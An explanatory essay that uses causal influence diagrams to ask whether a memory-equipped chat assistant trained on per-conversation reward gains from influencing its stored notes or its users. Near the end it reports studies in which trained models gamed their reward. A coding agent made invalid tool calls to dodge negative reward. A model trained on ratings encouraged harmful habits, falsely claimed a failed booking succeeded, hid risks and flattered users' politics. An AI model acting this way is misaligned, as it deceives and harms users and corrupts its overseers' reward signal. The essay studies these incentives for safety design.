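# Drawing the causal influence diagram of a chat assistant that remembers its users and is rewarded one conversation at a time

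## What a causal influence diagram shows, and the question put to it

A causal influence diagram is a graph that shows what a decision-maker can see when it chooses, what the choice affects, and which quantity counts as success. AI safety researchers use these diagrams to work out, before anyone trains a system, which parts of its surroundings the system could benefit from influencing. The method combines the influence diagrams that Ronald Howard and James Matheson developed for decision analysis with the causal graphs of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which every arrow runs from a cause to its effect.

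Consider a chat assistant with persistent memory. It stores information about a user during one conversation and reads it back in a later one, so a reply today can change the text that the model receives next week. Suppose that training scores each conversation separately and uses only that score to reinforce or discourage the replies in that conversation (per-conversation reward). Does the assistant have a reason to influence what is stored in memory for the next conversation? For example, it could cause a note to be stored that this user likes short, agreeable answers, which would make a high rating easier to get next time.

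The answer is probably no for the simplest version of such a system, because the later score belongs to another conversation and is never used to reward the reply that planted the note. But this depends on several facts about storage and training that are easier to assume than to check. Drawing the diagram requires deciding each one, because every possible arrow must be either included or left out.

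In this analysis, "having a reason" to influence the later conversation means only that doing so would change the number that training maximises. A system can have a reason in this sense without having wishes.

### Nodes, links and paths

The definitions come from *Agent Incentives* (2021), a paper by Tom Everitt, Ryan Carey and three co-authors. A causal influence diagram is a directed acyclic graph, which means that its edges are arrows and that following them never leads back to the same node. A decision node stands for a choice, and a utility node stands for a number that the decision-maker tries to make large. If there are several utility nodes, the decision-maker tries to make their sum large. Chance nodes stand for everything else.

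The meaning of an arrow depends on the type of node it points to. An arrow into a chance or utility node represents a causal influence. An arrow into a decision node is an information link, which means the decision-maker sees that variable before choosing and may or may not use it. A directed path is any route from one node to another that follows the arrows.

A causal influence diagram cannot contain cycles, but it can still represent an assistant whose replies change its memory and whose memory changes its replies. The memory store before Monday's conversation and the memory store before Thursday's are separate nodes, and the arrows run from the earlier to the later.

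A small example helps to fix the vocabulary. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in *incentives from a causal perspective*, describe a Mr Jones who decides each morning whether to water his lawn. He has read the weather forecast, and he knows whether the newspaper arrived. The arrows are:

- weather → forecast
- weather → grass
- forecast → sprinkler (information link)
- newspaper → sprinkler (information link)
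- sprinkler → grass

The sprinkler is the decision and the greenness of the grass is the utility.

None of these arrows carries a number. To get numbers, one needs a structural causal influence model, or SCIM (pronounced "skim"), which adds functions and a probability distribution to the graph. Every node other than the decision gets a function that computes its value from the nodes with arrows into it and from its own random term. The probability distribution is over these random terms, which are independent of one another. The decision node has no function because its value comes from the policy, a rule that turns what the decision-maker sees into what it does. Fixing a policy gives every variable a definite distribution, and an optimal policy is one with the highest expected total utility.

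Putting all the chance into separate random terms lets an analyst hold those terms fixed, change one variable, and recompute the rest. The definition of an incentive depends on this operation.

### The control incentive

The central notion is the instrumental control incentive, or control incentive for short. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) informally describes it as covering the variables that an agent "wants" to influence (the scare quotes are in the original). The precise definition uses a thought experiment in which the agent has two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through a variable X, and the other affects it in all other ways. There is a control incentive on X if changing only the first copy would change the agent's utility.

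In symbols, let D be the decision and U the total utility. Write $X_d$ for the value that X would take if the decision were d. Then $U_{X_d}$ is the utility that results when X takes that value while everything else responds to the decision the agent really made. This is a nested counterfactual, one "what if" inside another. Definition 17 of *Agent Incentives* puts a control incentive on X, in a decision context $\mathbf{pa}_D$ (a particular set of things observed), when for every optimal policy $\pi^*$

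$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U_{X_d} \mid \mathbf{pa}_D\,] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U \mid \mathbf{pa}_D\,]$$

for some alternative decision d. An earlier version by Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, spells out that the context must be one that can actually occur, with probability above zero. The condition covers every optimal policy so that an incentive does not come and go with the way a tie happens to break.

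The running example in that earlier paper is a lecturer who decides whether to put a lecture online. Posting it affects test results both directly and through attendance. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the class averages 70 without posting. Posting adds 8 points because students can replay the lecture and subtracts 5 because fewer of them attend, so the average becomes 73 and posting is the optimal decision. If the lecture were posted but attendance stayed at the value it would have had without posting, the average would be 78. Because this differs from 73, there is a control incentive on attendance.

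The optimal decision still lets attendance fall, which the definition allows because it uses "not equal" rather than "greater than". A control incentive on X means the decision's effect on X is included in the sum, but other effects may well outweigh it. So an assistant could have a control incentive on its memory store and still score best by giving a plain, honest reply.

### Reading the incentive off the graph

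Computing nested counterfactuals for a real assistant would require functions that nobody has. What makes the method usable is Theorem 18 of *Agent Incentives*: a diagram with one decision admits a control incentive on X exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. (X may also sit at the end of the path, as the utility node itself.)

The proof is short in both directions. If there is no such path, one of its two halves must be missing. If no path leads from D to X, the decision cannot affect X, so $X_d$ is just X and swapping it in changes nothing. If no path leads from X to U, changing X does not change U. Either way, the two expectations are equal for any functions and probabilities attached to the graph.

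For the other direction, suppose the path exists. One model on that graph with the incentive is enough. Let every variable take the value 0 or 1, let each variable on the path copy the one before it, and set every variable off the path to 0. Utility then equals the decision, so the only optimal decision is 1, which gives a utility of 1. If X instead takes the value it would have had under decision 0, the rest of the path copies that 0 and utility falls to 0.

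*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) separates the graph, which has only structure, from the model, which adds the numbers. A graph admits an incentive if at least one model on it has that incentive. A given model may lack it, perhaps because attendance hardly counts towards the test or because two effects cancel, so the criterion can overstate incentives. How often this happens is unclear. A result by Christopher Meek on a related property of causal graphs suggests that exact cancellation is rare, and Everitt and colleagues expect the result to carry over to incentives. If it does, a path nearly always means there is an incentive, though it may be negligible.

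A missing path settles the question for every model with that graph, but if there is a path, the analyst still needs numbers to answer it.

### Side effects, value of information and value of control

Three other concepts are similar to the control incentive, and confusing them leads to wrong conclusions about memory. The table compares them using the Mr Jones example, with a wet pavement added next to his lawn.

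| Notion | Test on the graph | Where it applies for Mr Jones |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | An information-carrying path links X to a utility node that the decision can affect, given the decision and what the agent already observes | Forecast, weather |
| Value of control | A directed path runs from X to utility, after deleting information links that cannot improve the decision | Weather, forecast, grass |
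| Control incentive | A directed path runs from the decision through X to utility | Grass |
| Side effect | A directed path runs from the decision to X, but none from X to utility | Wet pavement |

Value of information is positive when seeing X before choosing would raise the best achievable expected utility. The test for it is more complicated than the others because information can travel against an arrow as well as along it. For example, rain causes wet ground, so wet ground is evidence of rain. The newspaper fails the test because its arrival gives Mr Jones no information about the grass.

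Ross Shachter and David Heckerman described the value of control as the most one should pay a hypothetical wizard to set a variable as one likes. Everitt and his co-authors built their 2019 analysis on this notion, but Carey and colleagues object that it covers too much. Under that definition, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if no move could bring that about. Value of information has the same fault, since a pilot would value knowing the altitude even when the altitude sensors are beyond repair. Value of control therefore includes too many variables to be a good guide to what a system will try to do. The control incentive includes only variables that the system's own decision can influence.

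An agent can have a control incentive only on something that comes after its action. *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams* gives an example with a state before the agent's action and a state and a reward after it. The earlier state has value of information and value of control but no control incentive, because the action comes too late to change it. The later state and reward have both value of control and a control incentive. Similarly, the notes an assistant finds when a conversation opens may be useful to read, and better notes would help it, but no reply in that conversation can change what was already there. Only the notes it will find in the next conversation could have a control incentive.

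They may instead be a side effect. Influence with no path to utility can still be large and harm somebody, but the system gains nothing from it.

### A content recommender, before and after a redesign

The closest worked example in this literature is a social media algorithm that selects posts, which appears in both Carey and colleagues and *Agent Incentives*. The decision is which posts to show. The utility is the number of clicks over some time window. The posts influence the user's opinions, and the changed opinions influence the clicks, so a directed path runs

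posts → influenced opinions → clicks

and the diagram admits a control incentive on the user's opinions. The mechanism might be that a more emotional user is easier to predict. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom the 2020 paper quotes, made the same point about reinforcement learning on social media and the "filter bubbles" it can produce: "it changes you in a way that makes you more predictable".

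The designer could try to remove either of two arrows. Little can be done about the first, from posts to opinions, because posts do affect what people think. The second, from influenced opinions to utility, depends on the objective, which the designer controls. The proposed redesign rewards the algorithm for clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, before any posts had their effect. This removes the second arrow, and with it the control incentive. Posts still change opinions as much as before, but only as a side effect.

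In practice, the redesign is harder than deleting an arrow from the diagram. If the click predictor learned from users who had already seen many posts, its predictions may include the shift in opinion that the redesign was meant to exclude. Carey and colleagues suggest a predictor that treats posts as independent of one another, or one that learns from showing each user a single post. They also warn that the absence of an incentive on one variable means little if an incentive on a proxy for it leads to the same decisions.

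Per-conversation reward looks like a redesign of this kind. Replies still change the memory store and the user, but scores from later conversations drop out of the quantity that training maximises. The question is whether they drop out completely.

One can also cut the other half of the path. Everitt and colleagues discuss a question-answering system whose reward depends on whether its answer proves correct. People read the answer and act on it, so a prediction that a company will go bankrupt can help to bankrupt it, and the diagram has a path from answer through world state to reward. Stuart Armstrong's remedy, the counterfactual oracle, tosses a biased coin for each question. On heads, people read the answer, and the reward is zero whatever it says. On tails, nobody reads the answer, and a machine later scores it against what happened. The system is therefore never rewarded for an answer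 that could have influenced the world. For an assistant with memory, the equivalent would be to score only replies that leave no trace in any later conversation, which seems a serious drawback for a product whose selling point is that it remembers.

### Current use and limits

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to a new problem, getting an AI system to report honestly what it believes, including about things its developers cannot observe. In the paper's example, an AI weather reporter answers questions about sunshine that the developers haven't measured, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the training objective. The paper proves that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback during training is correct, because a system that learned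 to predict its evaluator's verdict would have earned the same reward.

That theorem also shows a limit of the diagrams, which describe what an optimal policy would gain under a given objective. Real training produces policies that are less than optimal, and a trained model may never learn to act on an incentive that exists. Everitt and colleagues concede that the assumption of perfect rationality is almost always unrealistic, but defend it as the limit that more capable systems approach. A control incentive also does not establish intent. It concerns whether optimal policies would gain or lose from control over the variable, which *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes from an agent's reasons for choosing its policy.

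The graph also doesn't show how strong an effect is. A path that moves the expected score by a thousandth of a point looks the same as one that doubles it. The criterion in Theorem 18 covers a single decision, but an assistant makes a new one in every conversation, so applying the criterion requires an extra assumption about how the later replies come about. Diagrams are also poorly suited to cases where an early outcome determines which later events can occur. For example, a user who is annoyed today may never open a second conversation. Decision trees represent such cases more naturally but are much larger.

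For a commercial product, the most serious requirement is that the analyst must know the true causal structure. Data on how variables move together is not enough, because, as Everitt and colleagues argue, most kinds of incentive are impossible to infer without a causal model. A finding that an incentive is absent therefore depends entirely on the diagram being correct. If the analyst does not know that a background process also writes to the memory store, the diagram will lack an arrow, and the criterion will rule out an incentive that the real system has.

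## Step 1: List what the assistant stores and who writes it

The best protection against a missing arrow is an inventory of what the assistant keeps from one conversation to the next. A conversation here means one chat thread with one user, and the letter $i$ numbers a user's conversations in order. Three of the diagram's variables concern memory:

- The memory store, $M_i$, is everything kept about the user outside the current thread that conversation $i$ could draw on.
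- The retrieved text, $K_i$, is the part of the store that the system places in the model's context, meaning the text the model works from when it replies.
- The memory write, $W_i$, is a change to the store that conversation $i$ causes.

A note can stay in the store for months without ever reaching the context, so $M_i$ and $K_i$ need separate nodes.

For each stored item, the analyst needs to find out who decides to write it, when that happens, what the write depends on, how the text gets back into a later conversation, and who can change it. Companies' help pages cover many of these points, but they are written to help people find a setting and leave out some of the facts that matter most for the diagram.

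### ChatGPT's saved memories

OpenAI began testing memory in ChatGPT in February 2024 and launched it that April. The first version kept a list of short notes called saved memories. A user could ask ChatGPT to remember something or let it pick up details itself. In an example from OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), a parent mentions that her toddler loves jellyfish. When she later asks for help with a birthday card, ChatGPT suggests a jellyfish in a party hat.

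The model writes a saved memory by calling a tool named "bio" during the conversation. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied these calls using data that 80 users had obtained under European data-protection law and donated. In the exported files, each call appears as a message from the model to the tool, and the text of that message is the memory.

In two datasets, the assistant saved most memories without an explicit request from the user. Only 84 of the 2,050 writes (4%) in the donated data came after a message with such a request. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, examined a larger collection from 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and found that over 95% of writes had no explicit request. OpenAI's descriptions suggest instead that the user usually starts the process. Its help page *How does “Reference saved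 memories” work?* defines saved memories as details the user has explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember.

Both teams searched for phrases such as "remember" or "note that" only in the message just before the write, so they would miss a request that the user worded differently or made several messages earlier. Zaman and Hoque reduced this problem by allowing for misspellings and including phrases in Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu. The remaining errors would have to be very large to overturn the finding that the model usually decides what to store.

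The model also decides when not to write. Even in conversations that produced a memory, it made only 2,050 writes across 22,971 exchanges, or about one for every eleven.

Dash and colleagues judged that 84% of the memories were based directly on what the user had said. This limits how an assistant could plant a note but doesn't prevent it. For example, the assistant could ask whether the user prefers short answers and then store the reply.

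### Dreaming, the background process

In April 2025, ChatGPT began to draw on past conversations as well as the saved list, through a setting OpenAI calls "reference chat history". Free users received a lighter version in June 2025, which covered recent conversations. The feature relied on the first version of what OpenAI calls dreaming, a background process that curates memories from the chat history. Saved memories stay until the user deletes them, but details from the chat history can change as the system revises what is useful to keep.

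OpenAI released the next version in June 2026. According to its announcement, *Dreaming*, the earlier process had never been good enough to work without the saved list. The new process synthesises a single "memory state" from many conversations, and the user can review a summary of it. Some users can still switch back to the older saved memories, so the diagram may differ between two users of the same product.

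When the model adds a note to a list, an analyst can trace that note to one conversation. A conversation's effect is harder to trace in a synthesised state, where a process rewrites the whole state and one conversation may only change the wording of a paragraph that dozens of others also shaped.

The state can also change without a conversation. In OpenAI's example, a memory that the user is going to Singapore in July becomes a memory that the user went there in July 2026 once the trip is over. The passage of time is therefore a separate cause of $M_i$.

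Under dreaming, the model that talks to the user no longer writes to the store. Its replies are still part of the chat history, so they may influence what the dreaming process stores. How much depends on whether the process uses the assistant's replies or only the user's messages, which OpenAI does not specify. Even if it uses only the user's messages, a reply can still affect the store by changing what the user writes later.

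### Files, apps and the user's own edits

Besides past conversations, ChatGPT's memory can include custom instructions (standing guidance that the user writes), files in the user's library, and content from connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's main help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*. If Gmail is connected, anyone who emails the user can add text to the store.

Most of this material has nothing to do with the assistant's earlier replies, but some of it comes from them. ChatGPT lets users group related conversations and files into a project and save a reply as a source for that project. This stores the assistant's own words unchanged, and later conversations in the project can draw on them. A user could also upload a report that ChatGPT drafted a week earlier.

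Users can correct the memory summary, edit or delete saved memories, and tell ChatGPT in conversation that something is out of date. These powers have limits:

- The summary leaves some remembered information out, so a user can't correct everything by reading it.
- Deleting a conversation does not necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it. To remove a fact completely, the user must delete it everywhere it appears, including in files and connected apps.
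- The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to use a piece of information but leaves the source in place. In the diagram, it acts on $K_i$ and leaves $M_i$ alone.
- Turning memory off keeps past conversations, and ChatGPT may create new memories from them if the user turns it on again.

How stored information gets back into a conversation is harder to observe. ChatGPT looks for context, such as past conversations, only when that is likely to improve the response. A "Sources" panel may then show which past conversation, file or email contributed, but OpenAI warns that the panel may not show every factor. An outside analyst can therefore see part of $K_i$ but can't be sure of having seen all of it.

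### Temporary chats and project-only memory

Some conversations can read from the store without writing to it. In a temporary chat, the user chooses before the first message whether ChatGPT may use existing memories. Either way, the chat creates and updates no memories while it remains temporary, according to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*. (In 2024, temporary chats could not read memories either, so older descriptions are out of date.) If the user allows existing memories, the diagram for that chat keeps $K_i$ and drops $W_i$. OpenAI also does not use such a chat to improve its models, so the chat should produce no training score.

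However, the user can save a temporary chat afterwards, which turns it into a regular conversation that may add to memory. Whether a write happens then depends on what the user does after reading the replies. If people mostly save the chats they liked, a pleasing reply makes a write more likely.

With project-only memory, conversations in a project can refer to one another but not to anything outside the project, and outside conversations cannot refer to them. The analyst should therefore draw a separate store for each project with this setting. Users cannot view a list of project memories, though they can view a list of their personal ones.

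Shared projects always use this setting, and a diagram with a single user does not cover them because several people's conversations feed the same store. The rules in OpenAI's *Projects in ChatGPT* imply that a reply to one member can become part of what the model reads when it answers another.

### MemGPT, where the model manages its own store

ChatGPT has moved towards writing memories in a background process. *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) describes a research system with the opposite design, in which the model edits its own store by calling functions. The system addresses the limit on how much text a language model can take in at once. It borrows its solution from operating systems, which move data between a computer's small working memory and its much larger disk.

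In MemGPT, the working memory is the main context, which is everything in the model's prompt. It has three parts: fixed system instructions, a queue of recent messages, and a block of key facts about the user and the assistant's persona. The paper's name for this block is "working context", but it is more commonly called core memory, including in the documentation for Letta, MemGPT's successor. The equivalent of the disk has two parts. Recall storage holds past messages, and archival storage holds any other text worth keeping.

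Suppose that in conversation 1 a user complains about long answers that argue with her. A write to core memory could go like this:

1. The program adds her message to the queue and runs the model on the whole main context.
2. The model outputs a call to the function `core_memory_append`, with the text "User likes short, agreeable answers".
3. The program checks that the call is valid, adds the line to core memory, and feeds the result back to the model.
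4. The call included a flag that requests another run, so the model runs again at once and produces its reply.

When conversation 2 begins, the line is already in the prompt, and the model reads it without having to look for it. If the model had put the note in archival storage instead, it would have to call `archival_memory_search` with a query such as "preferred style of answer". The program would then add any matching notes to the main context. (Letta has since replaced the first function with one named `memory_insert`, but it does the same job.)

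Unlike core memory, archival storage can hold notes that the model doesn't search for because it has no sign that they exist. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) calls this "memory blindness". In the diagram, the retrieved text $K_i$ depends on both what the store contains and the search that the model chooses to run during conversation $i$.

The design works as memory. With MemGPT, GPT-4 correctly answered 92.5% of questions about earlier conversations, compared with 32.1% when it had only a summary of them.

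Even here, the model does not make every write, so a single system can need several kinds. A component called the queue manager copies all incoming messages and model outputs to recall storage. When the prompt is nearly full, for example at 70% of the limit, it inserts a warning so that the model can save what matters. At the limit, it replaces older messages in the queue with a summary. Developers can also load text into archival storage, as Letta's *Agent memory & architecture* explains.

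### Claude, which moved writes into the conversation

Anthropic's assistant, Claude, changed in the opposite direction from ChatGPT. Its older memory system summarised a user's conversations in the background and updated the summary every 24 hours. In August 2026, Anthropic introduced a version that saves individual topics during the conversation. If a user mentions that a deadline has moved, Claude can take that into account in the next conversation, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*.

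The timing of each write belongs in the inventory because it affects which later conversations the write can influence. Under the older schedule of daily updates, something said in the morning might not reach a conversation that afternoon unless the user explicitly asked Claude to remember it. Conversation 1 could therefore influence conversation 3 without influencing conversation 2.

Users can read, edit and delete each topic in the settings. By default, Claude does not store sensitive subjects such as health or religion, and it never stores some items, such as government ID numbers. Deleting a conversation does not delete the memories it produced, whereas the older system removed deleted conversations from its summary. Memories can also come from outside the chat product, because Claude shares memory with Cowork, an Anthropic product for delegating tasks, and users can import memories from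 other companies' assistants.

On paid plans, Claude can also search old conversations, and each search appears in the current conversation as a tool call. A search can find text that was never saved as a topic, so the transcripts belong in $M_i$ too.

It is less clear which component writes the topics. Anthropic describes Claude as saving information on its own and notifying the user the first time it declines to save something sensitive. This suggests that the model that writes the reply also writes to memory, as in MemGPT, but a separate process running alongside the conversation could also fit the description.

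### Which writes are decisions

How to draw a write depends on who makes it. If the model issues the write, $W_i$ is a decision node, because the policy under analysis chooses it. If a background process makes the write, $W_i$ is a chance node with arrows from both parts of the transcript of conversation $i$, the user's messages, $Q_i$, and the assistant's reply, $A_i$. If that process revises an existing state, $W_i$ also gets an arrow from the old store, $M_i$. Edits by the user are chance nodes too, since the user isn't the decision-maker in this diagram.

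Who writes to the store affects how an assistant could influence its later inputs. A model that issues its own writes can store a note that leaves no trace in the reply. If a background process does the writing, any influence has to pass through the conversation. The path from the reply to the store still exists, but it has an extra step.

When the model itself writes to memory, a conversation contains two decisions, the reply and the memory write. The analyst then has to apply the single-decision criterion to each, assuming a fixed rule for the other.

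Drawing the background process as a chance node also assumes that it has no objective of its own. That assumption fails if developers train the process on the results of later conversations, as researchers have done in some systems using reinforcement learning. OpenAI describes a memory test in which the model is "rewarded" for using remembered facts correctly, but does not say whether it uses that reward in training.

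OpenAI also does not disclose how often dreaming runs or which model runs it. OpenAI may use conversations and remembered information to improve its models if the user's settings allow this, but it does not explain how on its memory pages. Neither company explains in detail how its system selects which memories enter a conversation.

When a fact is unknown, including the arrow is safer, because only a missing arrow can wrongly rule out an incentive. The table applies this rule to each mechanism and marks the unknown facts.

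| Mechanism | Who decides the write | When it happens | What it depends on | How it is read back | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT saved memories | The model, often without a request (decision) | During the conversation | Mostly what the user has said | ChatGPT selects what seems relevant; method not disclosed | The user |
| ChatGPT dreaming | Background process (chance) | Schedule not disclosed | Chat history and the passage of time; role of the assistant's replies not disclosed | ChatGPT selects what seems relevant; method not disclosed | The user, through an incomplete summary |
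| ChatGPT custom instructions | The user (chance) | When the user edits them | The user's wishes | As standing guidance for replies | The user |
| ChatGPT files and connected apps | The user or outsiders (chance) | On upload, or when app content changes | Outside events, and sometimes earlier replies | When relevant | The user, by deleting files or disconnecting apps |
| ChatGPT project-only memory | Automatic for conversations; the user for files (chance) | As the project grows; details not disclosed | Conversations and files in the project | Only within the same project | Users, by deleting chats or files; no list of memories |
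| ChatGPT temporary chat | No write unless the user saves the chat | After saving | The user's choice to save | Can read existing memories if personalised | The user, by saving or not saving |
| MemGPT core memory | The model (decision) | During the conversation | Everything in the main context | Always in the prompt | The model |
| MemGPT archival storage | The model (decision) or a developer (chance) | During the conversation or in advance | The main context, or the developer's choice | The model searches for it | The model and developers can add text |
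| MemGPT recall storage | Queue manager (chance) | With every message | Messages and model outputs | The model searches for it | No editing function for the model |
| Claude topics, 2026 | Probably the model (decision); mechanism not disclosed | During the conversation | What comes up in chats and Cowork tasks | In later conversations; selection method not disclosed | The user |
| Claude's older summary | Background process (chance) | Every 24 hours | Conversations outside projects | In every new conversation outside projects | The user |

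## Step 2: Draw one conversation, from the user's message to the reward

Consider again the user who complained about long answers that argue with her, and whose memory store now contains the line "User likes short, agreeable answers". She opens a new conversation and asks what the assistant thinks of her plan to leave her job. The diagram of this conversation starts with eight nodes. Four of them carry over from the inventory: the memory store $M_i$, the retrieved text $K_i$, the user's messages $Q_i$ and the reply $A_i$. The other four describe the user and the training process:

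- The user state, $H_i$, is her beliefs, preferences, mood and needs when the conversation starts.
- The reaction, $Y_i$, is what she does next.
- The rating, $F_i$, is any explicit feedback she gives, such as a thumbs-up.
- The score, $S_i$, is the number that training computes for the conversation.

When the diagram shows one conversation, $S_i$ can serve as the utility node. A diagram of several conversations needs a separate utility node, because training might use one conversation's score to reinforce replies in another.

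### From the message to the reply

Five arrows lead up to the reply:

- $H_i \to Q_i$: what she writes depends on what she wants and how she feels.
- $M_i \to K_i$: the system can retrieve only what the store contains.
- $Q_i \to K_i$: the system looks for memories that seem relevant to her message, so a question about work brings up different notes from a question about dinner.
- $Q_i \to A_i$ and $K_i \to A_i$: the model reads both texts before it replies. These are information links, because $A_i$ is a decision.

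The diagram deliberately omits two arrows. There is no arrow from $H_i$ to $A_i$ because the assistant cannot observe the user's state and has to infer her mood from her messages and the retrieved notes. There is also no direct arrow from $M_i$ to $A_i$, because a note can affect the reply only if it is in the context.

If the model searches its own archive, as in MemGPT, the diagram needs an extra decision node for the choice of search, after $Q_i$ and before $K_i$. In a longer conversation, the user's second message is both a reaction to one reply and an input to the next, so an analyst who wants to study individual turns should give each turn its own nodes. For questions about what carries over between conversations, one set of nodes per conversation is usually enough, with $A_i$ standing for the assistant's whole output.

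### From the reply to the rating

The reply influences the user's reaction ($A_i \to Y_i$). If the assistant praises her plan, she may thank it, ask for a resignation letter or close the window. Her state also influences her reaction ($H_i \to Y_i$), because a confident user and a worried one react differently to the same reply. Both her reaction ($Y_i \to F_i$) and her state ($H_i \to F_i$) influence the rating, since some people rate generously and most hardly ever rate.

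These arrows suffice only if $Y_i$ includes how the user takes the reply, even when she types nothing. If $Y_i$ covers only logged behaviour, the diagram should also have an arrow from $A_i$ straight to $F_i$, because a user can read an answer, press thumbs-up and leave.

The rating $F_i$ should be a chance node, separate from the utility $S_i$, because the user produces the rating and the assistant can only influence it. Training maximises the rating only if the developers build the arrow $F_i \to S_i$, and they can also ignore the rating, filter it or give it a small weight. Merging the two nodes would also hide how the reply earned the rating, so a thumbs-up for good advice would look the same as one from a user whom the assistant talked into a bad plan. Whether the plan was good for her has no direct arrow into $S_i$ and can affect it only through her reaction or rating.

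The rating also needs a value for "none", because users often don't give one. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Meta's chatbot gave a heart reaction to about 0.1% of messages. How training treats missing data can also create an incentive. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a case from Composer, a coding agent that Cursor trains on the responses of live users. The developers originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail and avoided the negative reward. The developers fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

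### Where the score comes from

The simplest rule uses the thumbs rating itself, so the only arrow into the score is $F_i \to S_i$.

A developer can instead extract a signal from the user's next message, and the diagram then needs the arrow $Y_i \to S_i$. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to classify user messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 27% of the messages were new attempts at the same request with some feedback, and only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction. In *OpenClaw-RL* (2026), personal agents learn from corrections and repeated questions while people use them.

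A method from Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, shows how a message can become a number. The model first writes a reply. After the user responds, the same model calculates how probable each token (a word or part of a word) of its reply would have been if it had known her response in advance. For the token $a_t$, with $\pi$ for the model's probabilities and $a_{<t}$ for the tokens before it, the training signal is

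$$\log \pi(a_t \mid Q_i, Y_i, a_{<t}) - \log \pi(a_t \mid Q_i, a_{<t})$$

Suppose a user asks for a yes or no and gets a sentence. She complains. Given her complaint, the extra words look less probable, so training discourages them. Here $S_i$ has arrows from $Q_i$, $A_i$ and $Y_i$.

The third source is a learned reward model, a separate model that predicts how much people would like the reply in a conversation. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out the standard form, in which human labellers compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. The reward model learns to score each response so that the larger the gap between two scores, the more likely labellers are to prefer the higher-scoring response. Its inputs are the prompt and the response, so the arrows are $Q_i \to S_i$ and $A_i \to S_i$.

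A reward model can also learn from ratings. Han and colleagues trained one on a million examples from Meta's chatbot to predict whether a reply would receive a heart. It takes as input the reply, the latest message and up to ten turns of conversation. When developers use the reward model to train the assistant, the assistant writes new replies that no user sees. The ratings used to train the reward model came from earlier conversations, so the diagram of the current conversation has no arrow from $F_i$ to $S_i$.

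Memory can also affect the score. In one method that Jin and colleagues tested, the reward model also receives a persona, a summary of the user's preferences drawn from her past conversations. The assistant receives the same persona before replying, so the persona belongs to $K_i$, and the diagram gains the arrow $K_i \to S_i$.

Developers often combine several signals, in which case $S_i$ gets the arrows of all of them.

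### Which variables the assistant could gain from influencing

If the score uses the thumbs rating, a directed path runs

$$A_i \to Y_i \to F_i \to S_i$$

and the diagram admits a control incentive on the user's reaction, by the criterion that such a path must run from the decision through the variable to utility. This need not be sinister. An assistant that solves a problem and gets thanked also earns its score through the reaction. But flattery and pressure use the same arrows, and nothing in the graph tells them apart.

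A reward model that takes only $Q_i$ and $A_i$ as input removes this path, and the reaction becomes a side effect. This offers less protection than it seems to, because the assistant will still get more reward by flattering, with or without a user present, if the reward model has learned that users reward flattery. Carey and colleagues warn about such proxies, which lead to the same decisions.

The memory store $M_i$ is upstream of the reply, so the assistant has no control incentive on it, no matter where the score comes from. An assistant that runs its own searches can still influence $K_i$ by choosing what to look up.

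Memory can have value of information, though. For this, the notes must reveal something about the user that her message does not, and the eight nodes alone do not allow it. The only arrow at $M_i$ goes to $K_i$, so nothing connects the notes to her state except through her message and the reply. The analyst has to add their common cause, the user's past, which shaped both the notes and the person she is now. Information can then travel along

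$$K_i \leftarrow M_i \leftarrow \text{past} \to H_i \to Y_i \to F_i \to S_i$$

In the example, the note about agreeable answers helps the assistant to predict that praise for her plan will earn a thumbs-up.

If the reward model reads only the message and the reply, the notes have no value of information, because their contents don't change the best reply to a given message. Adding a persona to the reward model gives the notes value of information again.

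| Source of the score | Arrows into $S_i$ from | Control incentive on the reaction $Y_i$ | Value of information for the retrieved text $K_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs rating | $F_i$ | Yes | Yes |
| User's next message | $Y_i$, and often $Q_i$ and $A_i$ | Yes | Yes |
| Reward model | $Q_i$, $A_i$ | No | No |
| Reward model with persona | $Q_i$, $A_i$, $K_i$ | No | Yes |

Whether training finds and exploits an incentive that the graph admits is an empirical matter.

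### An experiment with simulated ratings

The most direct evidence comes from Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Their main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which is small and old by current standards, and other language models played the users. They trained it with an iterated version of Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that learns from single examples marked good or bad and so suits thumbs ratings. Each round went as follows:

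1. The model held conversations from a fresh sample of starting situations.
2. The simulated user rated the model's messages on a scale from 1 to 10.
3. The sixteenth of conversations with the highest ratings became good examples, and the sixteenth with the lowest became bad ones.
4. KTO updated the model on these examples, and the next round used the updated model.

The conversations lasted one or two turns and came from four environments. In each of them, the model learned a harmful way to raise its ratings:

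- In therapy-talk, users wanted support for habits such as gambling or drug use, and the model learned to encourage them. It told one pharmacist that her plan to sell medicine from her workplace to pay for lottery tickets was clever.
- In booking-assistance, the booking tool failed where the user could not see it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.
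- In action-advice, users asked whether to try something risky. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more of them went ahead.
- In political-questions, it learned to agree strongly with whatever view the user held.

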